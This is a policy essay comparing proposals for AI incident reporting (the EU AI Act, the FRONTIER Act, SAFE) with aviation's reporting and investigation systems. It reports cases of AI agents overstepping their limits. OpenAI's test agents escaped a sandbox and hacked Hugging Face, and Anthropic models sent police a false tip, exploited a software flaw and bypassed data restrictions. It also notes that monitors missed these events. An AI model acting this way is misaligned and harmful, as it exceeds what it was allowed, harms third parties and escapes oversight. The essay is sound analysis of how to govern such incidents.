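While Annex 13 gives an investigation one objective, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives incident reports several, including warning authorities early about dangerous patterns and establishing "clear accountability for providers" and, to some extent, for users. A company that reports under Article 73 therefore helps build a record of its own responsibility.

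Under the EU AI Act, a provider must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that the provider must then investigate its own incident. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This resembles preserving the wreckage after a plane crash, except that the manufacturer investigates. Gardhouse and colleagues add that system providers have no specific duty to report their findings. An authority may therefore learn of an incident promptly but never receive a full account of its causes.

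A separate rule, Article 55, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission published a template for these reports, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes its assurance that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This assurance offers limited protection, because a court can still learn from a report when the company noticed a fault and what it did next. ICAO's definition of causes has a similar disclaimer, but Annex 13 backs it with separate proceedings and restrictions on the use of records. Neither Article 73 nor Article 55 adopts any of the three separations.

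Michael Chatzipanagiotis argued for changing this in a 2026 journal article, *Incident reporting and investigation under the AI Act*. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, summarises his argument as a call to separate reporting from liability and set up independent investigation authorities, as aviation does. Ansari agrees, and warns that without separate institutions, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. In Denmark, reports halved after a change in the law exposed them, which supports the warning about suppression.

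Aviation separates reporting from liability only partly, since the ASRS waiver does not stop lawsuits. To separate the two, the EU could exclude incident reports from evidence, spare prompt reporters a fine, or do both. Either change would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's stated aim of accountability, unless a different body pursued that aim with evidence it gathered itself.

### Who would investigate

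In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2024) drew on incident reporting in other fields and proposed an independent investigation agency for AI. They wrote that the United States then had no concerted policy effort even to monitor and document AI incidents. California and the EU have since adopted reporting laws, but the proposed agency has not been created.

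Of the reporting bills, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to creating an outside investigator. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to retain an independent verification organisation. The Commerce Department would license these organisations and check that they were independent of the AI industry. The organisations would have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment.

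An assessor of this kind could learn a great deal about an incident, but unlike the NTSB, it would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, which concerns compliance and risk more than the cause of one event. The developer would choose the assessor and presumably pay it. The assessor could refer violations of the verification rules to prosecutors, and would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill shields the assessor from most lawsuits but does not keep its reports out of lawsuits against the developer. Staff who spoke frankly to the assessor would have no promise that an enforcement case wouldn't use what they said.

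GovAI's brief recommends mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It criticises the EU for requiring neither independent investigations nor routine sharing of lessons across the industry. It also recommends that reporting rules cover incidents during training, testing and internal use, and specify which data developers must preserve. An agent may misbehave inside a company long before any customer uses it, and investigators may have no evidence to examine if the logs aren't kept.

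The brief also recommends trials of safe harbors to encourage early and candid reporting. Safe harbors and independent investigations would together give AI two of aviation's three separations. A trial makes sense because the aviation evidence does not show how much a given promise would raise reporting. A safe harbor's value would depend on which penalty it removed. A regulator can promise not to fine a company, as the FAA does for pilots, but it normally cannot stop a customer from suing. A company facing a large damages claim might care little about a waived fine, and only legislation could block the claim.

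GovAI's proposal goes beyond the NTSB's power to recommend changes. It would require developers to plan how to fix failures, and would have someone check that they made the fixes. An AI investigator that enforced its own recommendations would become a regulator, and witnesses would have the usual reasons to be careful about what they say. Leaving the follow-up to another body would avoid this.

In November 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026). The board could provide the first separation if it were independent of the agencies that enforce the rules and could obtain evidence from companies. Starting in 2022, an earlier federal body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, examined major hacks, but it could not compel companies to cooperate. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. The dismissals suggest that a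 board also needs legal protection from the government of the day, which Annex 13 treats as part of independence.

### SAFE copies the confidentiality of ASRS but not its waiver

SAFE is the most direct attempt to adapt ASRS for AI. The Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members include Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published the draft. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the alliance has more than 120 member organisations. Participants would report security incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE would identify recurring failures and turn them into tests and guidance that others could use. The Linux Foundation promises analysis "focused on learning rather than blame" and governance that no single company or part of the industry controls.

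According to the trade outlet Cybersecurity Dive, the proposal would give participants 72 hours to notify customers whose data had credibly been exposed, four business days to report to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to security limits.

The Linux Foundation cites ASRS as a system designed to analyse and respond to flight accidents. This misreading matters for SAFE because the ASRS waiver excludes accidents, whereas SAFE would take in incidents that had already harmed customers, who might sue.

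Like NASA, the exchange has no power to punish anyone. It also has no formal safe harbor, and as a private body it could not create one that bound regulators or courts. Existing legal duties would stay in place, and a plaintiff could quote the preliminary report a participant published within a month of the incident. SAFE offers a separate, collaborative way to learn from incidents, so it adopts part of the first separation but neither of the other two.

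In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot who used ASRS also compares it with SAFE. He had flown through the corner of restricted airspace near an airport after another radio call blocked part of the controller's instruction. He filed a report and received limited immunity. He thinks SAFE will succeed only if confidential reports lead to public lessons and the scheme wins trust beyond its members. SAFE also lacks an incentive to report like the immunity he received. An AI company would volunteer an account of its own failure in exchange for other companies' lessons, which it might hope to receive while reporting little itself.

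## Would the aviation rules work for AI companies?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The case is a good test of the aviation rules because both companies published accounts of it and outside researchers examined part of the record.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* of July 16, 2026, the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and said it had told law enforcement.

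*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) uses OpenAI's own report to set out what the company knew and when. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. A monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It said so publicly on July 21.

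OpenAI (2026) wrote in that statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But two people told Reuters that OpenAI realised its role only after Hugging Face's post, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. The difference bears on whether OpenAI's monitoring would have caught the breach without outside help.

OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings, which would probably count as near misses in aviation. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a security tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27. On-call staff investigated the June alert and decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

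It is less clear what OpenAI told the authorities. A spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The FBI declined to tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had disclosed the incident to federal authorities. GovAI notes that OpenAI notified the EU. California did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

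OpenAI investigated itself and published a 37-page report on August 26. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published 91 pages on how the agents had behaved. OpenAI had given them about 1,300 agent transcripts but set the limits of their work. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Mission Local put the period under review at June 26 to July 13, and Forlini put it at July 7 to 13, but both periods leave out the first warnings.

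Public officials have concentrated on liability. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), and California's attorney general announced an investigation. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on August 24. The state is investigating whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe broke consumer protection law, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

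### The same breach under aviation rules

If the United States had an AI counterpart to the NTSB, the agency would set the scope of the investigation itself, so it could ask why staff let the evaluation continue on June 27. OpenAI would join as a party and supply engineers who could interpret the logs, but it would not take part in the analysis. Hugging Face would probably qualify as a party too, because the agents ran their code on its servers. Hugging Face would have to keep the engineers it assigned to the investigation separate from anyone preparing a lawsuit, since the NTSB excludes claimants' representatives.

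The breach looked like the work of an unknown criminal for the first few days, so under the NTSB's rules the FBI might have taken priority in the investigation, at least until OpenAI identified its own agents as the source.

The investigators would publish factual reports, a probable cause and recommendations, within a year if they met ICAO's target. Annex 13's balancing test would protect what the on-call staff told them. The agents' transcripts are harder to classify, but they are probably closer to the raw readings of a flight data recorder, which Annex 13 leaves unprotected. They read like a cockpit voice recording, which it protects, but an agent has no career or privacy to lose if a court reads its words. OpenAI would still have good reason to redact passwords and unpatched security flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked only for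 redacted records. The Texas congressman Greg Casar complained in a letter from his office that OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested.

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for damages, a bar like the NTSB's would do little harm to its case. Hugging Face has its own log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. It could cite OpenAI's public admission and the August report, because the bar covers only the investigating agency's final report. It could also demand the records of the June 27 alert and question the staff who handled it. The jury would not hear the agency's opinion on whether the staff's decision contributed to the breach, so Hugging Face would have to pay an expert to give one.

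The AI Incident Reporting Act would also exclude OpenAI's own report to the government. Hugging Face can prove the break-in from its own records, but it would need OpenAI's ordinary logs and messages to prove what OpenAI knew in June.

### Crashes are visible, but many AI incidents are not

Scott Shackelford, a cybersecurity scholar at Indiana University, said in 2021 that it is "a lot harder to hide an airline disaster than a cyberattack", according to SC Magazine. An AI incident can be even harder to see if its only traces are in the developer's logs.

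Anthropic's disclosures in October 2026 show how long such an incident can go unnoticed, even by the developer. On July 18, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it when Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

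On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers several kinds of misbehaviour. Models had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but outsiders cannot easily check that judgement because it did not name the organisations, partly at their request.

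Even a deliberate search can miss incidents. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs in July and found three break-ins. Anthropic had overlooked a batch of transcripts. A fourth break-in, from January, came to light only in September, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

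The best reply is that aviation has invisible events too. A pilot can mishear an instruction without anyone on the ground noticing, and ASRS exists to collect reports of such events. Hidden incidents are therefore a reason to protect people who report. But a pilot usually knows about the mistake, whereas Anthropic did not know about the tip for ten weeks. A company cannot report something it has not noticed, even if it is promised leniency.

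The 10-day ASRS deadline would also be hard to apply, because it can start when the reporter should have known of a violation. Anthropic told the police nine days after it found the tip, but a regulator could argue that the company should have found it in July.

AI companies therefore need a duty to keep and search logs, and outsiders need ways to report incidents. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported unauthorised actions by an Anthropic model in its own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems that take reports from users and victims as well as companies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative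 AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. That figure covers all operational failures, so it is only a rough guide to how often monitors would miss a misbehaving agent.

### Pilots and companies have different reasons to keep quiet

ASRS protects individuals who might otherwise lose their licence and livelihood, whereas most proposals for AI would protect the company. For example, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think-tank IAPS, suggests safe harbors that shield developers from liability arising from their reports. A company can have its lawyers work out whether reporting an incident or staying silent would cost it more, and it can treat a fine as a business expense. An engineer who ignored an alarm gains nothing from the company's immunity and may still lose their job.

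However, only the company can report some incidents properly. A pilot can describe a garbled radio call from memory, but no single engineer could have reconstructed what some 700 agents did to Hugging Face. Aviation law also already gives companies some protection, because the bar on using NTSB reports as evidence helps airlines and manufacturers when families sue them.

The conditions of the ASRS waiver would need rewriting for companies. The waiver requires pilots to have gone five years without a violation. A developer that runs agents around the clock could hardly meet that condition, and once it had lost the waiver it would have no reason to report anything else. A better condition would be that the company has fixed the fault it reported last time. Staff would need their own protection from dismissal and discipline for honest mistakes. Denmark's experience is better evidence for protecting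 staff than for a company waiver, because Danish law protected the individuals who reported. It provides little evidence of how a company's legal department would respond to a safe harbor.

### Deliberate misuse and reckless choices

Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chair, doubted that his agency's methods would transfer easily to cyberattacks. Speaking alongside Shackelford in 2021, he said that almost all the accidents the NTSB investigates come from inadvertent error and that "nobody wants a plane to crash." He questioned whether the same was true of cyber incidents, where investigators must find a culprit as well as improve defences. The NTSB relies on openness for public confidence, while criminal cases normally require secrecy, and Hart knew of no precedent for an agency that handled both kinds of investigation.

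The same conflict would arise if a criminal used an AI model to attack a hospital. The police would want to keep information from the suspect, while safety investigators would want to warn other developers. Two bodies could divide the work, with the police pursuing the attacker and the investigators asking why the model's safeguards had failed. That would answer Hart's point about a single agency, though the investigators might have to delay publication.

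The Hugging Face breach fits neither of Hart's categories. The agents attacked on purpose, but Delangue believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Whether OpenAI was careless or reckless remains in dispute. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure how well the models could hack, and its staff let the test continue after an alert.

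The substitution test in just culture is whether comparable people in the same position would have done the same. Other developers had made similar mistakes. For example, Anthropic explained in its July post on the three break-ins that its models had internet access because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, although they were told in the prompt that they had none. These precedents may help excuse individual engineers, but they are a weaker excuse for the companies, because a bad practice can be common throughout an industry, and a company that has already been warned is in a different position from one that has not.

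Aviation rules give the worst conduct less protection, through the limits on the ASRS waiver and Annex 13's balancing test. An AI safe harbor could copy both. But a company that is unsure whether it would be protected may not report an incident, and this uncertainty is most likely in the most serious incidents.

### Liability may be one of the few checks on developers

When a court excludes an NTSB report, the FAA can still ground an aircraft or suspend a mechanic's certificate. The United States has no equivalent regulator for AI developers and no comprehensive federal AI law. Fortune noted that regulators have been slow to develop oversight, and that liability for rogue agents could fall on the company that created them. If lawsuits are one of the few things that make developers careful, a rule that weakens lawsuits could lead to more incidents.

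Legal compulsion also obtains evidence that companies would not provide voluntarily. OpenAI could decline to give Casar the logs, but refusing Alabama's subpoena would be much riskier.

Keeping the investigators' report out of court need not weaken lawsuits much, provided that the report is public and the underlying facts remain available. A victim who reads it learns which records to demand and which employees to question. Victims cannot sue over an incident they never hear about, so a scheme that reveals hidden incidents may increase accountability even if the jury never sees the report.

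That reply is much weaker when the bar is combined with secrecy, as in the AI Incident Reporting Act. Hugging Face could cope with the secrecy because it had its own log and forensic specialists, but a small business whose database an agent had damaged might not even learn which company's model was responsible. The case for shielding evidence is therefore strongest where investigators publish what they find.

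### What would make a company report?

Suppose a company knows of an incident that nobody outside has noticed. Let D be the added liability it would face if it reported, q the chance that someone discovers the incident anyway, and P the penalty for staying silent. If the company cares only about money, it reports when D is less than q × P.

The figures here are illustrative. If D is $10 million, q is 5 per cent and P is $2 million, the expected cost of silence is 5 per cent of $2 million, or $0.1 million, which is a hundredth of the cost of reporting. An evidentiary bar that cut D to $1 million would not change the decision unless P also rose above $20 million.

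A daily penalty raises P the longer the company stays silent, and outside monitoring raises q. The table uses a penalty of $2 million a day for 30 days, or $60 million in all, and monitoring that raises the chance of discovery to 60 per cent.

| Policy | D | q | P | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | 5% | $2 million | $0.1 million | Silence |
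| Bar only | $1 million | 5% | $2 million | $0.1 million | Silence |
| Daily penalty only | $10 million | 5% | $60 million | $3 million | Silence |
| Monitoring only | $10 million | 60% | $2 million | $1.2 million | Silence |
| Bar and daily penalty | $1 million | 5% | $60 million | $3 million | Reporting |
| Bar and monitoring | $1 million | 60% | $2 million | $1.2 million | Reporting |
| Daily penalty and monitoring | $10 million | 60% | $60 million | $36 million | Reporting |

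With these numbers, any two of the policies are enough to get the company to report, but no single one is. The last row matters for the argument about liability because its policies achieve this without restricting any evidence. Existing penalties are much smaller. California's legislature cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. At a 5 per cent chance of discovery, a $1 million fine adds only $50,000 to the expected cost of not reporting.

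Under the formula, a company that stays silent avoids D for good. But if discovery would bring the same lawsuits as a report, silence costs q × (D + P). The difference is small when q is low. When q is 90 per cent, D is $10 million and P is $2 million, silence costs $10.8 million, which is more than the $10 million cost of reporting, so the company reports. The original formula gives a cost of only $1.8 million for silence. Monitoring therefore does more to encourage reporting than the table shows.

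The model also assumes that the company knows what happened. If a daily penalty starts only when the company learns of an incident, the company could save money by not searching its logs. The model doesn't measure the quality of a report either, and a company might file a vague one to escape the penalty. IAPS suggests sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, with independent auditors to help detect it. The model also leaves out prevention. A lower D makes reporting cheaper, but it may also make the company less careful to avoid the incident.

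Reputation, leaks by employees and the wish to warn others are also missing, and they may explain some of what companies did in 2026. OpenAI admitted its role the day after it found the evidence, but Hugging Face had already published its account and held a detailed log, so OpenAI's role was likely to be discovered anyway. Anthropic's disclosure of the false tip is harder to explain by fines and damages, since the police had not noticed it and might never have.
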